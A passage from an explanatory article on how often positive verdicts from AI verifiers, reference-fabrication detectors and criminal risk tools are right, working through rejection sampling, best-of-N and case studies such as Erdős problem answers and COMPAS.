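Checks that work differently are more likely to catch each other's mistakes. *Theoria* (2026) compared a verifier that examines each reasoning step with two judges that assess the whole argument. Of the 15 problems on which at least one of them made an error, all three were wrong on only two. Requiring all three to approve an answer would let fewer wrong answers through, but it would also reject more right ones.

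Huang and colleagues tried a similar idea with a single model. Their method checks a proof as a whole, then in halves and smaller pieces, and rejects it if any check finds a flaw. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, it cut GPT-5-mini's FPR from about 34% to 18%, while the TPR fell from 92% to 85%. At a base rate of 2%, that would raise the PPV from 5% to 9%.

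## Sampling until the verifier approves

A user who needs only one right answer to a problem can draw outputs from the generator until the verifier approves one, then submit it. This is called rejection sampling. It requires a score threshold for approval, and the number of draws isn't known in advance. The main alternative, best-of-N, draws a fixed number of outputs, N, and submits the one with the highest score. It needs no threshold and can make all its draws at once.

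Rejection sampling with a perfect verifier would eventually solve every problem that the generator has any chance of solving. If the verifier is imperfect, the accuracy of rejection sampling is the verifier's PPV.

### The first approved output

Suppose a generator is right on a problem with probability π, independently at each draw. The probability that a draw is right and the verifier approves it is TPR·π, and the probability that a draw is wrong and the verifier approves it is FPR·(1 − π). The verifier therefore approves a draw with probability s = TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π). If it rejects the draw, the generator draws again.

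To end at draw k with a right answer, the process needs k − 1 rejections followed by a right output that the verifier approves. The probability of this is (1 − s)^(k−1) × TPR·π. Adding up over all k gives a geometric series, and the total is

accuracy of the first approved output = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)) = PPV

A rejection just returns the process to its starting point, so the tenth draw is no more likely to be right than the first. The average wait for something with probability s is 1/s draws, so

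expected draws = 1 / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives both formulas. For the verifier in the running example, on a problem where 2% of outputs are right, the formulas give these results.

| FPR | TPR | Average draws | Accuracy of the submitted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 8.7 | 15% |
| 1% | 50% | 50.5 | 50.5% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 184 | 82% |

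The user can raise accuracy only by raising the threshold, which increases the average number of draws. Some runs are much longer than average. At the strictest threshold, one run in twenty takes more than 550 draws.

Most users can draw only a limited number of samples. Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a right answer within N draws is PPV × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s is the chance that the verifier approves a given draw and a run with no approval counts as a failure. The threshold affects both PPV and s, so the best threshold depends on N.

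| Most draws allowed | Success at FPR 10% | At FPR 1% | At FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 4% |
| 100 | 15% | 44% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 50.5% | 82% |

Iyengar saw the same pattern with the software repair agent. A method that chose the threshold from a small labelled pilot used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more. On average, it came within 0.33 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

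### Problems the generator never solves

If the generator can't solve a problem, π is zero and every approval is wrong. Rejection sampling still ends, after 1/FPR draws on average, which is 10, 100 or 1,000 at the three thresholds above. The user gets an approved answer that looks like any other. The longer wait is only weak evidence that something is wrong, because waits vary so much.

Problems that a model almost never solves can be common. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 128 mathematics problems an average of 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten samples per problem would have included a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

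A PPV pooled over a set of problems can overstate the accuracy of rejection sampling. Suppose the generator is right 4% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half. The overall base rate is 2%, and at the strictest threshold 82% of all approvals are right, as before. But rejection sampling submits one answer per problem. It is right on 90% of the solvable problems and none of the others, so its accuracy is 45%. The pooled PPV is higher because solvable problems supply nine tenths of the approvals when every problem gets the same number of draws. The accuracy of rejection sampling is the unweighted average of the PPVs on the individual problems.

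Limiting the number of draws helps. With a limit of 500, the process returns an answer on 99% of the solvable problems but only 39% of the unsolvable ones, and 65% of the answers it returns are correct.

### The ceiling from weak unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already described this ceiling and measured it on programs. They used the ordinary unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier, and counted a program as correct if it also passed a much larger set of tests. For most models they had 200 programs per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task. With unlimited resampling, a model's accuracy would equal the average accuracy of its programs that passed the ordinary tests.

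This ceiling was lower for weaker models, and several of them could not match a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, however many programs they drew. Most of the effect came from the tasks with the poorest tests. The MBPP ceilings may be somewhat too low, since Zhang's audit found that fewer than half of the programs that failed a larger test suite were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues did remove 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the ordinary tests failed the larger suite, because they traced most of those failures to a fault in the suite itself.

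The paper reports a higher "false positive rate" for weaker models, using the term for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is one minus the PPV. Iyengar calculated the FPR in the usual sense from the same programs and found that it was higher for stronger models. On HumanEval it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because weak models write many more wrong programs. Suppose the tests pass every right program, and a weak model with an FPR of 1.5% is right 5% of the time. Its PPV is 78%. A strong model with an FPR of 31% that is right 85% of the time has a PPV of 95%. Even with unlimited draws, the weak model's 78% is below the 85% that the strong model gets from one draw with no verifier.

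Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. For Llama 3.1 8B, they classed 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy, which the model got right 87% of the time, and 42% as hard, which it got right 13% of the time. They estimated that the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. These figures determine the probability that a program is correct if it is the first to pass, at a given attempt.

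| Attempt at which a program first passes | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| 1st | 84% |
| 2nd | 58% |
| 3rd | 42% |
| 5th or later | about 37% |

On any single task, the chance is the same at every attempt. The average across the remaining tasks falls because the easy ones drop out early, and by the fifth attempt nearly all the tasks left are hard.

Under the earlier rule for weighing harm against benefit, the model should stop after two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, and after one if it does twice as much harm. At ten times the harm, even the first attempt isn't worth making. Using real samples instead of this two-level model, and assuming that computing was free, Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted.

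If a verifier gives scores, the user can raise the threshold as the budget grows, which can raise the ceiling on accuracy. A test suite only passes or fails a program, so its PPV on a given problem is fixed. The abstract of the paper's first version, *Inference Scaling FLaws* (2024), said that resampling can improve accuracy indefinitely only if the verifier is perfect, which is too strong for verifiers that give scores.

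### The slope at the start of the ROC curve

How far the ceiling can rise depends on the lower left corner of the ROC curve, where the threshold is strictest. As the FPR approaches zero, the likelihood ratio TPR/FPR approaches the slope of the curve at the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that if this slope is m, accuracy with unlimited draws approaches

m·π / (m·π + 1 − π)

If some right outputs score above every wrong one, the ROC curve starts above the origin. Sampling until the verifier approves can then reach 100% accuracy with a finite average number of draws.

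Three verifiers with an AUROC of 0.95 can therefore have very different limits on accuracy. The running verifier's scores are normally distributed, so its curve is infinitely steep at the origin and its accuracy approaches 100%. It needs about 330 draws to reach 90%. Of the two pass/fail verifiers compared earlier, A approves no wrong outputs, so it reaches 100% after 56 draws on average. B's curve has a slope of 10 at the origin, so its accuracy never exceeds 17%.

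Best-of-N has the same limit, since the highest score among very many outputs almost always comes from the same corner of the curve. With small N, the rest of the curve matters too. For N = 2, the submitted output is right if both are right, or if one is right and outscores the other:

accuracy of best-of-2 = π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUROC

For the verifier in the running example, the accuracy is 3.8%, up from 2% for a single draw. In this one case, the AUROC and the base rate are enough to determine the accuracy.

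For larger N, it is easier to work out the chance of submitting a wrong output. Any of the N outputs could be the winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − π. A wrong output wins if the other N − 1 all score lower. Using its score as the threshold, this means that the verifier would reject all the others. The FPR at that threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the proof that the area under the ROC curve is a ranking probability. Hence

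accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − (1 − π) × N × ∫ (1 − s)^(N−1) dFPR

where s is again the chance of approval, which varies with the threshold, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Here is the running verifier under both methods, with the same average number of draws.

| Draws | Rejection sampling | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15% | 13% |
| 50 | 50% | 41% |
| 184 | 82% | 70% |

Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws whenever the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. Rejection sampling stops as soon as the verifier approves an output, which leaves more draws for runs where the early outputs score poorly. Best-of-N always draws the same number of outputs and submits the highest-scoring one, even if they all score poorly.

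A larger N can make best-of-N less accurate only if the ROC curve is not concave. In the earlier example, where 1% of wrong outputs scored above every right one, a batch of 184 outputs has an 84% chance of containing at least one of these high-scoring wrong outputs, and best-of-N then submits a wrong output. As N grows, accuracy in this example falls towards zero.

In practice, the better method depends on the scores available. Iyengar tested best-of-N with a score that combines many weak verifiers. On one set of mathematics problems, this method was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers that language-model judges had approved. On graduate-level science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge's approval. The two methods used different scores, so the comparison doesn't test the theorem.

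The same limit may apply to training. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the verifier's approval and penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible model produces the same outputs as rejection sampling with that verifier. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the analysis to generators that cover the good answers poorly.

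### Small budgets do not predict large ones

A developer might hope to try a few draws per problem and extrapolate. The two formulas for rejection sampling show why this fails. Multiplying the expected number of draws by TPR·π gives the PPV, so

accuracy = average draws × π × TPR

With only a few draws, the threshold is loose and most verifiers approve nearly every right output. Because the TPR is close to 100%, accuracy is roughly the number of draws times π, whichever verifier is used. At an average of five draws, B looks slightly better, with an accuracy of 10% compared with 9% for the running verifier. B reaches its limit of 17% at 8.5 draws, while the running verifier reaches 82% at 184.

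Dorner and colleagues prove that even if accuracy is known exactly for every sampling budget up to some limit, it could still end up at 0% or 100% as the budget grows. If the ROC curve is concave and accuracy is still rising at that limit, accuracy can't fall afterwards, but it could stay level or rise to any value up to 100%.

The researchers tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the harder MATH500. The generators and verifiers were open Qwen3 and Llama models. A verifier reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 0 to 10, and in most tests the researchers averaged five such scores. For each of a few GSM8K questions, they drew and scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve, and compared the predicted accuracies with simulated ones.

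The predictions were close to the simulated results, within one percentage point on one question with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator. However, the same 1,000 answers supplied both the ROC curve and the simulation, so the match mainly confirms the algebra and doesn't show how well a curve from one sample predicts results on another. On another question, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, best-of-N gave almost the same accuracy with every verifier up to N = 3, and then the accuracies diverged.

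The researchers also ran rejection sampling and best-of-N on the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and at most 25 draws per problem for rejection sampling. Rejection sampling was more accurate for the same average number of draws, but best-of-N caught up at larger budgets. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed the same at small budgets but clearly differed at larger ones.

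On the single questions, rejection sampling often stopped after a few draws even when the threshold was the highest possible score, because the verifiers gave that score so often. With such a verifier, a larger sampling budget can't be used to apply a stricter threshold.

### Verifier gain

If the probability that the first approved output is correct equals the PPV, a developer can estimate how much resampling would improve accuracy before doing it. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the verifier's precision (its PPV) minus the solver's accuracy. In the running example at an FPR of 10%, the gain is 15% − 2%, or 13 percentage points.

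Their 37 open models have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek series. Of the nine datasets, two contain mathematics problems, four contain questions on general or specialist knowledge, and three contain generated puzzles (sudoku, matrix multiplication and the logic problem 3SAT).

To check whether gain predicts real improvement, Lu and colleagues took 12 of the models and paired each as solver with each as verifier, for 144 pairs. The solver tried each problem until the verifier approved an answer, up to ten times, and submitted its last attempt if the verifier approved none. The correlation between predicted and actual gain was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since the formula assumes unlimited attempts. A correlation shows that the predictions put the pairs in roughly the right order, but the predicted gains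 could still be too large or too small.

The predicted gain could be far from the actual gain, because the formula uses one PPV for the whole dataset. In the earlier example with half the problems unsolvable, the formula predicts a gain of 80 points from the pooled PPV of 82%, while unlimited resampling gives a gain of 43. Averaging the PPVs of individual problems would correct this, but it requires several labelled answers to each problem.

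Gain also depends on the solver's accuracy. With a TPR of 85.2% and an FPR of 10%, the same verifier adds 13 percentage points when the solver is right 2% of the time, 49 at 25% and 4 at 95%. Gain is a good measure for choosing a verifier for a given solver, but comparing gains across solvers mixes the verifier's quality with the solver's accuracy.

The study's best-known result is that its 21 models with post-training (further training after the initial training on text) gained least when they checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from other families. Strong solvers' higher false positive rate (FPR) on their own and their family's answers helps explain this. On answers from other families, their FPR was slightly lower than weak solvers'. FPR was also higher when the solver's and verifier's written solutions were more similar, both within and across families.

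Lu and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards solutions that resemble their own. This is plausible, but part of the higher FPR may come from the solver's strength. A strong model checking itself is checking a strong solver, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators' mistakes are harder for any verifier to catch. A strong solver also leaves less room for gain from verification. A cleaner comparison would give each verifier wrong answers from its own family and from an equally strong outside model. The family labels are also imperfect, since the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

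Another reason for the small gains from self-checking, the researchers suggest, is that newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Gains were also larger on mathematics, sudoku and 3SAT than on factual questions. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving it, but checking a factual answer requires knowledge of the fact.

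## Three cases in which most positive verdicts were wrong

Few evaluations publish enough counts to calculate a PPV. This section covers three that do, on mathematical proofs written by AI, references in scientific papers, and predictions of violent crime.

### Answers to open Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website that labels each one open or solved. In early December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then labelled open. Aletheia writes solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and a built-in verifier judges whether they might be correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians then graded them and set aside 12 as ambiguous.

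| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not an answer to the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Valid answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

If "correct" means only that the argument is valid, the PPV is 31.5% (63 of 200). If the answer must also address the intended question, the PPV is 6.5% (13 of 200). Counting all 12 ambiguous answers as correct would raise these figures only to 35% and 12%. For a user who wants only new results, the PPV is 2%, because nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Two of the four remaining answers solve only part of a problem.

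The verifier could hardly have caught most of the 50 misdirected answers. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site, so it often used a different, equally legitimate meaning of a technical term. Other problem statements contained copying errors, and in one case Erdős's own published wording was faulty. A verifier that reads the same statement as the solver can check whether the argument fits the statement, but it cannot detect that the statement is wrong.

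The grades are also somewhat uncertain. Most of the graders were not specialists in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly to narrow the answers to 27 candidates for the experts. Five mathematicians graded one answer, and four accepted it. The fifth rejected it because of a step labeled standard in Aletheia's output, and they still disagreed after discussing it. These figures come from one agent in one week of 2025, and later systems have solved much harder Erdős problems.

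### What the rejected answers could change

Nobody graded the other 488 answers, so the verifier's TPR and the base rate are unknown. The counts still put a lower limit on its FPR.

Assume that the verifier judged one answer per problem and that the grades are right. If all 488 rejected answers were wrong, there were 488 + 137 = 625 wrong answers, and the verifier approved 137 of them:

FPR ≥ 137 / 625 = 22%

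If some of the rejected answers were right, there were fewer wrong answers in total and the FPR was higher. The ambiguous answers can't lower the bound, because any that were wrong would add to both the numerator and the denominator.

The 22% bound depends on both assumptions. If a fifth of the 137 "flawed" answers were valid, the bound would fall to 18%. If Aletheia drafted and rejected several answers to a problem before one passed, the verifier rejected more wrong drafts than the 488 counted here, so its FPR per draft could be lower than 22%.

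The counts also limit how much the verifier can have helped. PPV is TPR·π divided by the approval rate, and TPR can't exceed 1, so the share of right answers among those approved can be at most 700 / 212, or 3.3, times the share among all answers. That is a modest improvement, but it spared a small team from reading 488 answers, and Feng and colleagues say they could not have graded all 700.

### Machine-checked proof

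A proof assistant such as Lean is a much stricter verifier. The solver writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used Lean to test five AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom had picked them from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. Each model had one attempt per conjecture to prove it or its negation, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

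A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models (two earlier GPT models from OpenAI and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable) resolved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more, including a question that Erdős first asked in 1931.

The check accepts a proof only if the statement and every definition behind it are identical to those in a trusted copy of the conjecture, the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and the kernel accepts the whole proof when it runs it again from scratch. A model therefore can't pass by proving a similar statement, redefining a term or assuming the result. A false approval would require a bug in the kernel, the comparison program or the isolated environment where they run. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in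 Lean, mentions one such bug, which affected Lean's soundness.

With Lean as the verifier, GPT-6 Astra produced accepted proofs for two of the 68 conjectures and none for the other 66. Its solve rate was only 3%, but the PPV of the accepted proofs is close to 100%. A weaker verifier would have produced a higher count of "solved" problems. Suppose a model gave right answers to two of the conjectures and wrong ones to the other 66, and the verifier had an FPR of 22%. The verifier would approve about 14 or 15 wrong answers along with the two right ones, for a PPV of 12%. Each model also kept working until a proof passed or the budget ran out, so an imperfect verifier would have approved even more wrong answers, as in rejection sampling.

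The strictness lowers the TPR. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, often because the argument relies on published results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may therefore substantially understate the models' mathematical ability.

Formalising Aletheia's answers in Lean would have fixed only part of the problem. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), a discussion among Lean users, Joseph Myers pointed out that it could help to separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 valid ones, but would do less to show whether the valid ones had proved anything interesting. Removing every flawed answer would have left 63, of which only 13 addressed the intended question, a PPV of 21%. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician on the Aletheia paper, wrote in the same discussion that he had argued for automatic translation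 into Lean, but the team decided against it because somebody would have had to check that each translated statement was faithful.

For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 formal statements came from an existing public collection. An automated system wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each of those against the original problem. This check matters because a valid proof of a formal statement may not settle the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier proof search over 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It resolved nine statements belonging to seven problems, and all nine formal proofs were valid, but only four of the seven problems were clearly settled. A fifth depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős had intended, and for the other two the search had settled only some parts or a variant.

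### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating a citation.

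These numbers are not enough to calculate a PPV. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but they include only errors that somebody found within a day. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI therefore released results on about 9% of them, but that percentage doesn't measure how many of the results are right.

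About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not. This is only weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable, because all three were withdrawn because of a single sign error. The Xena post also warns that readers need to run certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for this release.

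A reader also needs to check which theorem the code proves. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes the Xena post's count that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers offers a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who took the Lean code as approval of these papers' main results would be mistaken, because the code doesn't check them.

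In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A single space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure would disprove it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report shows that Lean accepted OpenAI's proof for one such space. The six papers also state that infinitely many exist, which goes beyond the theorem Lean accepted.

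### Detectors of fabricated references

HALLMARK is a reference-checking benchmark by Kim and colleagues. Most of its genuine entries are papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the bad entries by altering genuine ones, had language models invent others, wrote some by hand to evade detection, and collected 108 from real papers. The bad entries cover 14 types of fault, from an identifier that leads nowhere to a title with one or two words changed.

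Thirteen tools classified the entries in a benchmark of 1,119, 54% of which were bad. Twelve were language models working without lookups, and one was a program that checks only whether an entry's DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, exists. Their FPRs ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. Here are five of them, with PPVs calculated at the benchmark's 54% base rate.

| Tool | TPR | FPR | F1 on the benchmark | PPV on the benchmark | PPV if 2% of entries are bad |
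|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 0.89 | 87% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 0.77 | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 0.73 | 61% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 0.63 | 92% | 16% |
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 0.35 | 86% | 9% |

F1 is a common summary of a detector's performance, equal to 2·PPV·TPR / (PPV + TPR). GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both have a higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at a 2% base rate their PPVs are at most a quarter of Gemini's. False flags lower F1 only slightly on this benchmark because more than half of the entries are bad. A program that flagged every entry would have a PPV of 54%, a TPR of 100% and an F1 of 0.70, which is also higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. At a 2% base rate, that program's F1 would fall to 0.04, while Gemini's would be 0.24.

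A model's AUROC does not determine its PPV. Sonnet 4.6 has an AUROC of 0.927 and a PPV of 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 all have AUROCs of about 0.74, but their PPVs at a 2% base rate are 9.3%, 5.5% and 2.9%. These three models rank entries about equally well overall but differ in how readily they flag them, with false positive rates of 10%, 25% and 62%.

A conference with 10,000 submissions, with 50 references each, has 500,000 entries to check. If 10,000 of these are bad, GPT-5.1 flags about 8,400 bad entries and about 201,000 genuine ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flags about 24,500 genuine entries, but fewer than half of the bad ones. An editor who most fears missing a fabrication, and has enough people to check the flags, might still prefer a tool with a higher TPR.

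A base rate of 2% is probably too high for ordinary submissions. The company GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. That is about 1% of papers, and the share of references that are fabricated must be far smaller. When Kim and colleagues examined real submissions, they couldn't distinguish the rate from zero. At a base rate of 0.5%, Sonnet 4.6's PPV would be under 3%.

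### Why the FPR did not hold still

The benchmark's FPRs also depended on which papers were tested. Kim and colleagues tested the language models on 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent to be in the models' training data. GPT-5.1's FPR rose from 41% to 76%, because it tended to flag papers it did not recognise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's FPR rose from 5% to 25%, which would cut its PPV at a 2% base rate from 16% to 5%.

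Claude Opus 4.7's FPR stayed at about 7%, which gives a PPV of about 17%, so it would have been the better choice for recent papers. It accepted 84% of the genuine papers whose authors it could not recall, which is some evidence against the explanation that it had seen these papers in training.

The FPR changed even under the same model name. With the same prompt and settings, Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the older genuine entries in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Its TPR also rose, from 75% to 91%, but its PPV at a 2% base rate fell from 18% to 11%.

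Encouraging Sonnet 4.6 to answer "uncertain" lowered its FPR from 12.1% to 1.5% and its TPR from 91% to 67% on a sample of 150 entries. The lower rates would give a PPV of 48%, but the 1.5% comes from a single false flag among fewer than 70 genuine entries, so the true FPR could be several times higher.

Giving the models access to databases did not solve the problem. In the May tests, Sonnet 4.6's FPR rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could call a reference-checking tool. Models with such tools tended to flag an entry after a single failed lookup, although every database lacks some genuine papers. To isolate this effect, Kim and colleagues applied fixed rules to results from three databases. Flagging entries missing from at least one database gave an FPR of 73%, while flagging only those missing from all three gave 5%. The stricter rule also cut the TPR from 84% to 25%, because the title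 of an altered entry for a real paper still matches a database record.

### A two-stage checker

The best results came from a checker that sends only doubtful entries to a language model. Its first stage, the same researchers' program bibtex-updater, compares each field of an entry with several databases. This stage settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five tool calls per entry. Entries that neither stage could resolve counted as flagged.

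The two stages together had a TPR of 99.0% and an FPR of 3.7% on one set of entries and 5.8% on another. At a 2% base rate, these give PPVs of 35% and 26%, so most flags would still be wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are optimistic because they developed the first stage alongside the benchmark's list of faults.

They also depend on what counts as a hallucinated reference. Four of the 14 types cite a real work with wrong details, such as the wrong conference or a shortened list of authors. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML told its reviewers to count a reference only if they could find no document with a similar title. ICLR, another conference, also counted references with egregiously wrong details. When Kim and colleagues treated flags on the four types as false accusations, 16 of 20 tool configurations changed rank, and bibtex-updater alone overtook the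 two-stage checker.

The effect on PPV could be large, since careless mistakes are probably much more common than invented papers. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 references are invented and 500 are real works with wrong details. At the rates from the second set of entries, the two-stage checker would flag nearly all 510, along with about 550 correct references. About 48% of the flags would be right for an editor correcting any kind of error, but only 1% would be right for a conference looking for fabrication.

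### Predictions of rare violence

Each year in the United States, risk assessment tools sort more than a million defendants into risk categories before trial, and a "high risk" flag can influence whether a judge detains them. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) examines how often flags for violence are correct.

The data come from Broward County, Florida, where 4,743 people had scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, and records of later arrests. Of these, 17.3% were arrested again for a violent offence. COMPAS had flagged 39.6% of that group as high risk, along with 9.2% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3 and a PPV of 47%. But only 2% to 5% of defendants are typically arrested for a violent felony while awaiting trial. Pollanen applies the same likelihood ratio to those base rates and calculates the ratio needed for half of the flags to be right.

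| Share arrested for violence | PPV at a likelihood ratio of 4.3 | Likelihood ratio needed for a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 47% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 18% | 19 |
| 3% | 12% | 32 |
| 2% | 8% | 49 |

The last column is the "wall" in the paper's title. Pollanen estimates that existing tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. Recalibrating their scores would not help, because it changes the probability assigned to each score but not how people are ranked, so the tools could still flag only the same groups.

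These tools rank people too poorly for a stricter threshold to help. A review of 19 tools found a median AUROC of 0.68 for violent reoffending, and the Public Safety Assessment, a newer and widely used tool, had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.66. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a tool with an AUROC of 0.65 would reach a likelihood ratio of 32 only at a threshold that flagged about one in a billion of the people who go on to be arrested for violence. Real scores won't follow the normal curve that far out, but a usable threshold is still very unlikely.

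The PPVs of 8% to 18% projected for lower base rates are rough estimates. The Broward figure covers a broader set of offences than violent felonies before trial, and COMPAS may be better or worse at predicting the narrower outcome. A ratio of 32 is still implausible because other tools have low AUROCs.

Pollanen also considers the objection that the base rates exclude the most dangerous defendants, because judges kept them in jail. Doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would lower the required ratio to about 16, still well above what the tools achieve.

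Pollanen argues that heavier policing makes flags less reliable. People in heavily policed areas collect more arrests and charges even if they never become violent, and tools count these as risk factors. In an example with inputs chosen for illustration, two groups have the same 3% base rate and the same TPR, but heavier policing raises the FPR from 1.1% to 14.8%, which lowers the PPV from 64% to 11%. In Broward, the FPR was 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants, which fits the argument but doesn't establish that policing caused the gap.

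The limits Pollanen acknowledges include relying on one public dataset and using arrests to measure violence, since arrests also reflect where the police look. The paper leaves open the use of these tools for ranking people, for planning for whole populations, and for measures that don't take away anyone's liberty.

There is a reasonable case for such uses. At a 3% base rate, COMPAS would flag about 10% of defendants, including 40% of those later arrested for violence. Offering everyone flagged counselling or help with housing would reach four times as many of the people at risk as offering it to the same number of defendants chosen at random, and would do little harm to those who didn't need it.

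Detention does far more harm when the flag is wrong. If a court detains everyone flagged at a PPV of 12%, then for each person it holds who would have been arrested for violence, it also holds seven or eight who would not. Judges who predict violence without a tool face the same low base rate, so the tools' low PPV doesn't show that unaided judges do better.

### Base rate, false positives or definition

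We can calculate how low the FPR would have to be for half of the positive verdicts to be right if each TPR and base rate stayed the same. In the row for Aletheia, we count any valid argument as correct and assume that all the rejected answers were wrong.

| Case | Base rate | FPR | FPR needed for a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 9% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 on references | 2% | 41% | 1.7% |
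| Gemini 2.5 Pro on references | 2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| COMPAS on violence | 3% | 9.2% | 1.2% |

Aletheia's verifier approved too many flawed arguments. Cutting its FPR from 22% to 10% would have made half of its approvals valid. For anyone who wanted answers to the questions Erdős intended, the definition of "correct" was the larger problem. Even if the verifier had rejected every flawed argument, its PPV for those answers would have been 21%.

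For reference checking, GPT-5.1's FPR is 24 times too high, so a better detector would make a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro already has a low FPR, and most of its flags would be wrong mainly because bad references are so rare. The definition of a bad reference also matters, because it determines whether flagging a wrong conference name counts as a correct detection or a false positive.

The low base rate is the main reason most flags were wrong in the COMPAS case. At Broward's base rate of 17.3%, nearly half of the flags were right, but with the same true and false positive rates, only 12% would be right if 3% of defendants were arrested for violence. Part of the difference between these base rates comes from how violence is defined, because counting more offences makes the outcome more common. Predicting any new arrest, which happens to 20% to 30% of defendants, would allow a much higher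 PPV, but it would not help a judge identify who is likely to be violent.

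## Writing up an evaluation so that readers can work out the PPV

Readers can calculate PPVs for these cases only because the researchers published counts or error rates. Many evaluations report only an AUROC. Adding counts or error rates would take little work, since anyone who can calculate an AUROC already has the scores and labels that determine the TPR and FPR at every threshold.

### What to report

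A reader needs the following to work out how many approvals will be right.

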